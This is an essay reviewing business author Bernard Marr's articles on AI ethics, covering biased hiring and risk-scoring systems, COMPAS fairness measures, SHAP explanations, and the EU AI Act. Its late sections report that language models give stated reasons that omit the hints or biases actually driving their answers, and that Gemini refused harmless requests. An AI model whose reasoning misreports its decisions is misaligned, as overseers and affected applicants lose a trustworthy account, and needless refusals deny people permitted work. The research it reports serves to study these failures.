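# Bernard Marr on AI ethics, bias, explainability and responsible AI

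## Bernard Marr and how his articles on AI ethics are made

Bernard Marr is a business author, consultant and Forbes columnist who writes about technology for managers. He regularly writes about AI ethics, the question of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence, and treats it as a practical matter for companies. He asks how an AI system can harm customers and staff, what a firm should check before it buys or builds one, and what the firm loses if it gets this wrong. To the last question, he almost always answers that a company that uses AI carelessly loses people's trust, and that the technology fails without it.

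According to the biography on his website, Bernard Marr began his career as a research fellow at Cambridge Judge Business School and then at Cranfield School of Management, and left academia in 2006 to found the consultancy Bernard Marr & Co. He says there that he has written 23 books, including *Data Strategy*, *AI Strategy* and *Generative AI in Practice*, and has more than five million followers and subscribers, though his page for advertisers, *Amplify Your Message Through a Leading Tech & Business Voice*, puts the audience at 4.5 million. He also says that LinkedIn has ranked him among the world's top five business influencers, and that he has worked with organisations including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Bank of England and NATO.

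The bookseller Porchlight Books introduced Marr as a "Big Data guru" and strategic performance consultant in an older author note, *About Bernard Marr*. He now calls himself a futurist. His writing on ethics started with big data, the usual business term in the 2010s for collecting and analysing very large stores of information, much of it about people.

### The basic terms

Most of the AI that Marr writes about uses machine learning. A programmer gives a computer many past examples instead of writing out the rules of a decision, and the computer adjusts a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit the examples. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default would supply old loan files and records of who repaid. These are the training data, and the finished model tends to repeat the patterns in them, including patterns the bank would never defend in public. Marr (2025) briefly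 makes the same point in *5 Dangerous Myths About AI Ethics You Shouldn’t Believe*, noting that people produce much of the data, so their prejudices can end up in the machine.

Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes in an automated system that unfairly disadvantage a group of people. Marr (2024), in *Building Responsible AI*, describes two causes. A company may collect data that leaves out or under-represents an age group, gender or ethnic group, or its programmers may unintentionally write an algorithm that favours certain outcomes.

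A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Marr (2025), in *8 AI Ethics Trends That Will Redefine Trust And Accountability In 2026*, attributes this partly to the systems' complexity and partly to suppliers who keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. A supplier could end the secrecy by publishing its methods, but the system would still be complex.

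*Why Responsible AI Could Be Your Biggest Competitive Advantage* (Marr, 2026) defines responsible AI as AI use that is secure, fair, transparent and accountable. Other lists are similar. *Building a Responsible AI Framework*, a guide from Harvard DCE, Harvard University's continuing-education division, has the same four principles plus privacy. Marr's omission of privacy is a little surprising, because it was the first thing he worried about.

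### What a Forbes contributor is

Marr's column appears on the website of Forbes, the American business magazine. He is a contributor, an outside writer who publishes under the Forbes name but is not part of its newsroom. According to *Big Business* (2023), a report in the Columbia Journalism Review, Forbes had around two hundred people in its newsroom and at least two thousand contributors.

Lewis DVorkin, then chief product officer at Forbes, started its contributor network in 2010. He told Poynter (2012), a journalism institute, that Forbes editors and staff looked at each applicant's experience and credentials and turned many away. This process vetted the writers rather than their individual articles. A decade later, Joshua Benton of the Nieman Journalism Lab harshly criticised the system in a passage that Talking Biz News reprinted, calling the contributors "barely vetted, unedited".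 He counted almost 3,000 of them in 2019 and said that some received a few hundred dollars a month, with more for hitting traffic targets, while others received nothing.

Forbes has tightened some of this. By the time CJR reported, it had stopped paying contributors by the number of visitors, and its chief content officer, Randall Lane, had set up a desk to review their work. Staff journalists told CJR they thought the desk was inadequate, though CJR did not describe what the desk checks or when. Brooker (2025), in *Forbes cuts dozens of contributing writers*, reported for the trade publication Press Gazette that Forbes had ended a batch of contracts and now expected at least two articles a month from each contributor. A Forbes spokesperson called the cuts part of a routine review and said that more than 200 new contributors had joined that year. Forbes was hiring editing staff again in January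 2026, when Roush (2026) posted the advertisement in *Forbes seeks an associate editor for contributors*.

Forbes chooses its contributors, reviews their work in some way and drops some of them, but this doesn't show whether an editor checked a given fact in a given column before publication. Readers should therefore want to know where a statistic or legal case in one of Marr's articles came from, as they would with any other commentator. However, complaints about a network of thousands of contributors are weak evidence about any one of them, so Marr's articles have to be judged on their own merits.

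### How he builds an article

Marr usually writes his articles as numbered lists. In *5 Dangerous Myths*, he gives each item a heading and a paragraph or two. Most of the headings state what he wants the reader to believe, such as "AI Is Not Neutral", rather than the myth. In *8 AI Ethics Trends*, he gives each prediction for the coming year a heading and one short paragraph.

Within this frame, Marr gives brief company examples. In *Building Responsible AI* he covers seven cases of bias in under 300 words, from an Amazon recruitment tool to an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare needs, and names the investigators in two of them. His articles tend to end on trust. The fifth "myth" is headed "Trust Is Paramount", the eight trends end with ethical AI as the foundation of public trust, and another article on his site ends with a warning that companies that get AI wrong will erode their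 users' trust and hurt their products' chances of success.

This works rather well for a manager with ten minutes. Someone who has never thought about training data learns that a hiring system can discriminate without anyone intending it, and learns roughly what to ask the supplier. Marr also names software for testing models and suggests the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as a starting point for a company's own. In one article he even says that a firm whose AI use fits those principles and the United Nations' development goals is probably well on its way to using AI ethically.

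The details Marr leaves out are mostly those a reader would need to check or carry out his advice. In *8 AI Ethics Trends*, he writes that recruitment for entry-level administrative and clerical jobs has fallen by "a reported 35 percent", but doesn't say who reported it, for which country or over what period. He also writes there that court rulings on copyright have gone both ways, but names no case. In *Building Responsible AI*, he tells companies to audit their models regularly, but doesn't say who should do the auditing, how often, or what result would be bad enough to stop a launch.

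### Interviews and paid work

Some of Marr's material comes from interviews with one executive at a time. On *Bernard Marr's Future of Business & Technology Podcast*, he has talked to Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, and Jim Wilson of the consultancy Accenture. His articles on bias include similar interviews with Rumman Chowdhury, then at Accenture, and Ted Kwartler of the AI software firm DataRobot. People in such jobs see how companies use AI, which few academics do. But they also work for firms that sell help with the problem under discussion, and an article based on one interview includes nobody else who might dispute how big the problem is or whether the product fixes it.

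Events can follow the same pattern. SAS's *Here's how to take the first step towards ethical AI* describes a web conference that Forbes organised with SAS, a seller of analytics software. Marr gave a keynote, and the panel included two people from SAS and one from Accenture.

Marr also openly sells writing and publicity to companies. His *Amplify Your Message* page offers newsletter articles on LinkedIn, filmed interviews with company figures, case studies, white papers and customised books. On an older page about the same business, he explained how he handled commissioned articles. The client brought a topic, and Marr wrote a LinkedIn article on it, promoted it to his followers there, and republished it in his newsletter and on his website. He put the usual readership at between 30,000 and more than 100,000. He also offered to film an interview with a company and write an article from it,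 and gave Amazon, Oracle and Cisco as recent examples. Elsewhere on the site, he offers blog posts and articles for a client's website, a magazine or one of his own blogs.

None of these three pages offers a place in his Forbes column. In a separate article on contributor networks, CJR noted that publishers' guidelines have long barred contributors from taking money for coverage.

Marr's own website mixes commissioned work with reposted columns. At least some of the commissioned work is labelled. A recent article on AI and productivity opens with the words "Paid partnership with Atlassian", a maker of workplace software. *5 Dangerous Myths*, *8 AI Ethics Trends* and *Building Responsible AI* have no such line.

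Marr lists Amazon, Google and IBM as business partners. In *Building Responsible AI*, he uses Amazon's recruitment tool and Google's job advertisements as examples of bias, and a few paragraphs later recommends two testing tools, one from Google and the other, AI Fairness 360, originally from IBM. A reader can reasonably keep these relationships in mind without assuming that clients get gentle treatment or that the relationships determine what he writes.

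### From big data to AI agents

Marr's oldest articles on these topics are about data and hardly mention AI. In *3 Massive Big Data Problems Everyone Should Know About*, Marr (2021) names privacy, security and discrimination as three concerns that "should keep people up at night". The website dates the article 2021, but he must have written it earlier, because he refers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as due in 2018. In *Why Big Data Isn’t A Dirty Word*, a companion piece with the same website date, Marr (2021) expects the law "next year", so he wrote it in 2017.

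He argued that people had largely lost control of what companies knew about them, and that even someone who gave up technology might not regain that control. He thought American lawmakers could follow the European Union, whose law allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. He wrote that companies should be open about what data they collect and why, both because it is right and because stricter rules were coming. He also worried that firms held more data, on more connected devices, than their scarce security specialists could protect, though he hoped data analysis might catch attackers.

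In the early article's section on discrimination, Marr worries that companies will know too much about people. Lenders already used credit scores and insurers already relied heavily on data, and he feared that businesses could use everything they knew about people to exclude some of them. The later *Building Responsible AI* puts more emphasis on systems that misjudge people because their data is skewed. The early article already touches on this problem in a short checklist, where Marr advises companies to make sure that their data represents their consumers, that they know its biases, that their algorithms "prioritise fairness", and that their results hold up against ordinary statistical methods, though he does not say what would count as fair.

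*Why Big Data Isn't A Dirty Word* contains nearly all of Marr's argument about trust. Cancer detection and self-driving cars need huge amounts of personal data. People will share it only if they believe that companies will use it properly and keep it safe, and every breach or misuse gives them a reason to refuse. Eight years later, *5 Dangerous Myths* makes nearly the same argument about AI instead of big data, and adds that people who distrust a system will also decline to use it.

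Between those dates, Marr adopted the vocabulary of AI ethics. At the SAS event, held after the coronavirus pandemic began, he spoke about biased data, black boxes and the need for more explainable AI, and suggested that organisations set up an ethics council to review proposed uses of AI internally. In 2024 he wrote separate articles on transparency and bias. Dating them takes some care because he often republishes his Forbes columns later, sometimes under new titles. *Building Trust In AI* (Marr, 2024) was on Forbes by 6 May of that year, and an article with the same opening sentence, *Examples That Illustrate Why Transparency Is Crucial In AI* (Marr, 2024), appeared on his own site on 28 May. Similarly, Marr's *5 Dangerous Myths* came out on Forbes on 14 May 2025 and on his site on 30 June.

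Much of the list in *8 AI Ethics Trends*, dated November 2025 on the website, is new. It begins with copyright, and whether the makers of books, pictures and music should be paid when a company trains AI on their work. Next are AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Marr asks how far they should go without a person's approval and who is responsible for the damage, and in *The 8 Biggest AI Agent Trends for 2026* he expects them to raise new problems of trust. The list also includes deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people, and employees' use of AI at work without their employer's knowledge. The last item is the black box, a topic familiar from his earlier articles.

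The three big data problems have almost disappeared from that list. None of the eight headings is about privacy, security appears only in a mention of cyber attacks, and bias is one item in a list of harms for which somebody should be accountable. In 2017 Marr wanted customers to be able to withdraw consent from companies holding their personal data. The 2025 list still includes consent, but now from writers and artists, who might give or refuse it before a company trains on their work.

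## What Marr says about biased AI, and how his cases hold up

Marr argues in *Building Responsible AI* that scale makes bias worse, whether the bias comes from the data or the algorithm. He writes that because an AI system makes huge numbers of predictions, it can magnify even a small bias "exponentially". Suppose a search engine shows mostly white men when someone searches for people in high-paying jobs. An image generator trained on those results will tend to draw a white man when asked for a doctor or a lawyer.

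"Exponentially" is too strong for most of his cases. A bank that runs a slightly biased model on a million loan applications repeats the same small unfairness a million times, but the bias against each applicant doesn't grow. Bias can grow in the image example, where one system's output becomes the next one's training data.

Marr (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Has A Problem With Bias, Here’s How To Tackle It*, quotes an interview with Rumman Chowdhury of Accenture about a third source of bias. She says that a company can have "perfect data and a perfect model" and still get unequal results, because the world behind the data is unequal. In her example, a firm trains a hiring model on its own records of whom it hired and promoted. The records are complete and the model fits them well, but if managers promoted middle-aged white men partly because of their age, race and sex, the model will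 recommend more of them.

This is a problem for advice that starts with repairing the data. Adding more women to the records won't help much if the records accurately show that managers passed women over. Someone has to decide that past promotions are the wrong thing to predict, and checking the quality of the data won't lead them to that decision.

The problem shows up in one of Marr's own cases, an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick out patients who needed extra care. He correctly writes that it underestimated the needs of black patients because less money had been spent on their care. *AI can be objective/unbiased*, a page on the AI Myths website, gives the details. The designers had no direct measure of health, so they used healthcare costs. Black patients tend to run up lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they have worse access to care, so they looked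 healthier than they were. They made up 17.7% of the patients selected, and researchers calculated that the figure should have been 46.5%. The designers needed to predict something other than cost, because the fault would have remained even if every bill in the data had been correct and the sample had been perfectly balanced by race.

### His remedies

In 2024, Marr recommended regular audits with tools such as AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If. He also said companies should collect data balanced by age, gender, race and any other factor that could lead to bias, have people check decisions before anyone acts on them, and hire diverse data and engineering teams. He cites no study for the last recommendation.

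Chowdhury's three steps overlap with this list. The first is to check that nothing in the code perpetuates bias, particularly when a model's predictions repeatedly fail to match reality. The second is to use AI to look for bias, and Marr mentions IBM's work on software that compares decisions in similar cases. The third is to address bias within the company, since a model trained on society's data won't be better than society unless somebody designs it to be. That step addresses her own objection, but the article doesn't explain how a company would do it.

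Marr (2022), in *The Problem With Biased AIs (and How To Make AI Better)*, adds two ideas from Ted Kwartler of DataRobot. One is a grievance process for people who feel that a company has treated them unjustly. The other, which Kwartler calls "humble AI", is to send everyone who scores close to the cutoff, perhaps between 40% and 60%, to a human reviewer. Many systems turn a probability into a decision with a single cutoff. If the cutoff is 50%, an applicant at 51% passes and one at 49% fails, although their scores are nearly the same.

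This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it only catches cases where the model is uncertain, and a biased model can be very confident. If a model has learned to mark women down heavily, a good female candidate might score 15%, well outside the band, so nobody would review her application.

### The cases against the record

Amazon's recruiting tool is probably Marr's best-known example. He writes that it gave women lower ratings "simply because fewer women applied", which left less data to assess them. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, gives a more specific explanation. Amazon trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the models came to favour the language male applicants tended to use. They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess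 club captain", marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and rewarded verbs such as "executed" that appear more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

Marr is right that the shortage of women mattered. But a shortage alone would mostly make a model's predictions about women less certain, whereas these models scored applicants lower for signs that they were women. This inaccuracy affects his argument more than the others do, because it suggests that more résumés from women would solve the problem. Bias was also only one reason Amazon scrapped the tool, which often recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

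Marr writes that many jurisdictions have banned facial recognition in law enforcement, "including the entire European Union". The EU has no general ban. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include finding victims of abduction, preventing a terrorist attack and tracing suspects in serious crimes. The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk and permits them under conditions. Even the ban on live use only began to apply in February 2025, eight months after the website's date for Marr's article. Marr (2023) was more accurate in *When Bytes Bias*, an interview with the journalist Meredith Broussard, where he mentioned a ban "in some jurisdictions". The error could badly mislead a company that sells such systems in Europe, but it doesn't affect his point that the software misidentifies some groups more often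 than others.

Marr (2021), in *How Do We Use Artificial Intelligence Ethically?*, says that Google created "a huge database of facial images called ImageNet" with far more white faces than non-white ones. ImageNet is a general collection of labelled pictures, not a database of faces, and Google did not create it. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, then at Princeton University, introduced it in a 2009 paper. London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots* says it links to 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories and was partly funded by Google. Google has its own collection called Open Images, which The Economist's *Demographic skews in training data create algorithmic errors* (2021) lists separately from ImageNet.

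Marr's argument holds without this example, because he could have used a real one. AI Myths cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender did best on men and lighter-skinned people and worst on darker-skinned women. One face dataset they discussed was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. ImageNet had a different fault, which counting white and non-white faces would not have revealed. According to *Representing the Underrepresented*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Li and colleagues had to remove racist and sexist labels that the dataset had inherited from an older database of words.

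### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

COMPAS is software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Marr's 2024 article says that the US government designed it, but a private company, Northpointe, developed it and sold it to public authorities. The correction is useful to business readers because it makes COMPAS a case of a supplier that sold a product to customers and kept its formula secret.

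The investigation Marr cites is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend (the false positive rates). It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving a low score to 48% of those who reoffended, compared with 28% of black reoffenders.

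*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remains.

Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. This was roughly true. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the black defendants whom COMPAS flagged reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants it flagged. Northpointe also said that the gap in errors should be expected from an unbiased test when two groups have different score distributions. ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

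Both sides were using the same results and dividing by different totals. Northpointe started from everyone with a high score and asked how many reoffended. ProPublica started from everyone who did not reoffend and asked how many had a high score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect test generally cannot come out equal on both counts if the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof rests on one equation:

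$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here FPR is the false positive rate and *p* is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders the test misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ.

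In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 people reoffend at rates of 50% and 20%. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
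| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

People in Group A who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in Group B, although the tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense. The developer could close the gap by lowering Group A's false positive rate to 10%, but if 60% of flagged people must still be reoffenders, the tool can catch only 75 of that group's reoffenders instead of 300. A court could instead raise Group B's false positive rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 240 more of its members. Only 27% of the people flagged in Group B would then reoffend, compared with 60% in Group A.

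In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some gap was unavoidable once the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Marr writes in the Chowdhury interview that the cause of the disparity is "unknown" because nobody outside the company could audit the algorithm. Northpointe's formula was secret, but Chouldechova didn't need to see it to explain why a gap had to exist.

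The theorem doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, though. ProPublica counted arrests, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, policing explains part of the gap between 51% and 39%. Chowdhury's point about accurate records of an unequal society applies here. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender.

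Marr's early advice to "prioritise fairness" therefore leaves open which kind of fairness to pursue. Northpointe and ProPublica could each have claimed to be following it. AI Fairness 360 can help a company measure bias, but as AI Myths points out, somebody still has to decide what to aim for, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has examined 21 definitions of fairness. A reasonable choice depends on who bears the consequences of each mistake. A wrong flag at a bail hearing can keep someone in jail. In the hospital system, a wrong flag only leads to some extra attention, so missing someone who should have been flagged matters more.

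Marr comes closest to this problem in the Broussard interview. Broussard describes two children splitting the last cookie. A computer would give each of them half, but real cookies break unevenly, so one child takes the bigger piece and lets the other choose the television programme. Marr concludes that people shouldn't rely too heavily on computers for social problems. This is reasonable, but a company that already scores applicants or borrowers has to set cutoffs, and it needs to know which errors each cutoff makes more common and which it makes less common.

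### Google's image generator

A company can also try to balance what a system produces. Google tried this with its chatbot, Gemini, by tuning the model to show a wide range of people. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) announced a pause in Gemini's pictures of people three weeks after the feature launched. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reported outrage over pictures of black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Raghavan admitted that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*). The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

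Marr's 2024 article, published a few months later, recommends balanced data but doesn't directly discuss balancing outputs. It does count a search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men as bias, which implies some standard for what the results should look like. They could match the real proportion of white men among chief executives, or they could show every group equally. The Economist points out that more representative pictures would not remove real-world imbalances, but that correcting the ones that datasets exaggerate would help people. For a picture of German soldiers in the 1940s, the only sensible standard is the historical record.

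In this case, Marr's advice to test models holds up better than his advice to balance them. Trying a few dozen historical requests before the launch would probably have exposed the fault. In a note to staff that Michigan Public (2024) quoted, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised similar steps, including better launch processes and more "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

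### Language models that read job applications

Most of Marr's cases involve systems built or bought for one job. Employers now also sort applications with large language models, the general-purpose technology behind chatbots. The bias that researchers find in these models often favours women, the opposite of the bias in Amazon's tool.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models fictitious applications for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications, answering yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. The applications in a pair were identical except for the name, one typical of black Americans and the other of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured the black-sounding names,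 by up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most later ones favoured women. The comparison includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that whole generation, but the results for the newer models are fairly consistent.

The kind of audit Marr recommends could catch this if it were big enough and checked for bias in both directions. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in only 5.8% of pairs. A company that tested 500 pairs would expect about 29 such cases, perhaps 20 in favour of the white-sounding name and 9 against, which is too few to rule out chance. Marr's advice on balanced data hardly applies, because an employer that rents a language model has no control over how the developer trained it.

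The test also has to resemble the real job. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with models that showed little bias in simple tests when instructed not to discriminate. They then added ordinary details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favoured black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Removing names didn't reliably fix this, because the models could infer race from a college affiliation, and the models' written reasons for their decisions didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by neutralising the patterns inside the models that tracked race and gender. This requires access to a model's internals, which customers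 of commercial models usually don't have.

The pattern is different for age. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten openly available models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, changing only the race, gender and age of one applicant. They compared each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a raw model to follow instructions and give useful answers. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten had shifted in that direction.

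They also counted the applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually turn down. That share rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the rise came because the models agreed more about who was better qualified, which is partly what employers want. But the share was 20.1% among applicants over 40 and 14.5% among younger ones. These results support Marr's worry about scale better than his own image example does. Someone rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the other employers use models with the same bias.

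Marr tells companies to consider age, and his cases include iTutorGroup, whose hiring software marked down older applicants. An employer that audited its own model carefully could find the age gap, but it could not tell whether the same applicants were failing everywhere else, so Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits across firms. Their profiles were simplified and synthetic, but Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports worrying patterns of rejection in the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in actual use. A grievance process would help few of these applicants because, as critics of such tools told Dastin, candidates may never know that an employer used one.

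The remaining safeguard is human review, which Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI systems, some of them deliberately racially biased. The candidates were equally qualified men, and participants picked white and non-white men at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, the trade publication HR Dive reported. Bias fell by 13% among participants who first took a test designed to reveal their own unconscious associations.

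## Transparency, explainability and privacy

Marr also wants companies to be open with the people their AI systems affect. His articles on this tend to conflate three things a company can do separately. Transparency is openness about where a company uses AI, what data it trained the system on and what it does with people's data. Explainability is the ability to say why a system produced a particular output, in terms a person can understand and check. Consent is a person's informed and specific agreement to a use of their data or work.

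Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. The bank could tell all its applicants that an AI model scores them and list the data it uses, yet not know why the model turned this applicant down. It could give an accurate reason, such as high debts, without mentioning that a model made the decision. Or the applicant could knowingly agree to let the bank's software read their account statements, then be refused without being given a reason. Consent requires some openness, because nobody can agree to a use they haven't heard of, but it doesn't oblige the bank to explain the result.

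In 2021, Marr treated transparency and explainability as separate tips, "Be transparent" and "Make it explainable". His example of transparency was the Royal Bank of Scotland, a client of his, which told customers what data it collected and what they got in return. In a later article, *Building Trust In AI*, he puts much more under transparency, including Adobe's statements about its training images, Salesforce's flagging of answers that may be wrong, and a Microsoft tool that helps developers interpret their models. A bank manager who follows the later article could publish a thorough data policy and think it also covered the need to explain refusals to applicants.

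### His case for transparency

Marr's *Building Trust In AI* gives three reasons for companies to be transparent. Customers want to know how and why companies make decisions with their data, and they distrust black boxes. Transparency also helps a company find and remove biased data. Finally, the law increasingly requires transparency, so a company with an opaque system risks a large fine.

His examples suggest another reason, which may be more persuasive to a business. Artists and writers have sued OpenAI, claiming that it trained its models on their work without permission, and Marr notes that some people think OpenAI's users could face claims too. A company that buys an image generator therefore has a financial interest in knowing what the supplier trained it on, even if its own customers don't care.

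The argument about bias is weaker, because a company can audit its data without showing it to anyone. Marr says opacity makes faults like those in Google's image generator hard to find, but Google traced them to its own tuning. Publication helps outsiders find faults the staff missed or ignored, but outsiders may not need the training data to do so. ProPublica found the gap in COMPAS's errors by comparing its scores with later arrests.

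### From "no excuse" to "very difficult"

In 2021, Marr wrote that there were now ways to explain even the most complicated deep learning systems, so there was "no excuse" for continued mystery about a company's algorithms. By May 2023, he had changed his position. In *Explainable AI*, Marr (2023) called AI "just too complicated" to understand easily and said that making a system explainable can reduce its performance. In November 2025, he wrote that algorithms are so complex that it is often very difficult to know for sure how they make decisions. None of the three articles mentions the change.

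Both positions are partly right, because the difficulty depends on the kind of model. A conventional credit model takes a fixed list of features, such as income, debts and length of employment, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. A widely used method called SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and an average score and divides it among the features.

In an invented example, a model uses two features, income and debts, to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying. It gives the average applicant an 80% chance and one particular applicant a 40% chance. SHAP starts from the average and puts in the applicant's real details one at a time. The estimate falls to 70% with only the real income, to 60% with only the real debts, and to 40% with both. The effect of each feature depends on which one goes in first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

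| Change in percentage points | Income | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income goes in first | −10 | −30 | −40 |
| Debts go in first | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | −15 | −25 | −40 |

The bank can now tell the applicant that debts counted against them most and income somewhat less. In general, the contributions $\phi_i$ of all the features add up to the gap between the score $f(x)$ and the average $\phi_0$:

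$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

With 12 features there are about 479 million possible orders, so the software tries only a sample of them. The result also describes only how the model behaves. If the model uses an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for race, SHAP can show that the postcode lowered the score, but a person still has to work out why and whether it is acceptable.

Marr's 2021 statement is nearly right for a model like this. A bank that can't give a reason for a refusal probably hasn't made much effort to find the reason.

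### Asking a language model for its reasons

Large language models are harder to explain because they have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and running one many times takes a lot of computation. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues calculate in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) that an efficient form of SHAP needs about 440 runs of the model to explain one loan application with 21 features.

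It takes much less effort to ask the model why it made its decision. Marr suggested a similar possibility in 2023, that later versions of tools like ChatGPT might be able to annotate AI algorithms in plain language. But the reason a language model gives may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it convinces the reader but doesn't reflect the process that produced the output. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) therefore treats a model's stated reasons as unverified claims, to be checked against SHAP.

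AlMarri and colleagues made this check on four small, openly available models. Each model estimated the chance that borrowers would repay, and the researchers used SHAP to measure how 12 numerical features affected the estimates. They also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The answers matched SHAP on 25% to 67% of the features, depending on the model and the wording of the question, while guessing would have matched 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on what a feature's name suggested. The models predicted repayment only modestly well, so the result may not carry over to the best current systems. They were also asked about features in general, not about why one applicant was refused.

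Stronger models have also left things out of their written reasoning. Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. According to the researchers' summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, though there was generally less of it in models trained to reason at length.

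Such an omission matters most when it hides a bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for these cases in hiring, university admissions and loan approval (using 2,500 synthetic loan applications). The search flags a bias only if a characteristic significantly shifts the model's decisions and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. It found such biases in the hiring task. An employer or bank that read only the model's reasons would miss such biases.

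When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that a fact is missing, a researcher can easily test the reason by adding the fact and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models answering quiz questions. About 32% of the specific reasons were false because the supposedly missing fact was already in the text. Where the fact was missing, adding it shifted the choices of one group of three models more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the effect did not appear in a second group. A bank could run the same test on its own system. If the system's stated reason for refusing an applicant is a lack of proof of income, the bank can add the proof and see whether the answer changes.

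Some evidence is more positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do in similar cases. They helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations contain information about how a model decides, but they leave many of its decisions unpredicted. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure whether explanations are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and calls the problem open.

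Marr's 2025 position is therefore the better guide to language models. A lender might sensibly use a conventional model to set the score, SHAP to identify the reasons, and a language model only to put those reasons into readable English.

### What European law requires

Marr wrote in 2024 that the European Union's forthcoming AI Act requires AI in critical uses to be transparent and explainable. This is broadly right, but the Act splits the duties between different companies. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. One of Marr's examples, a bank's fraud detection, is therefore not in that category.

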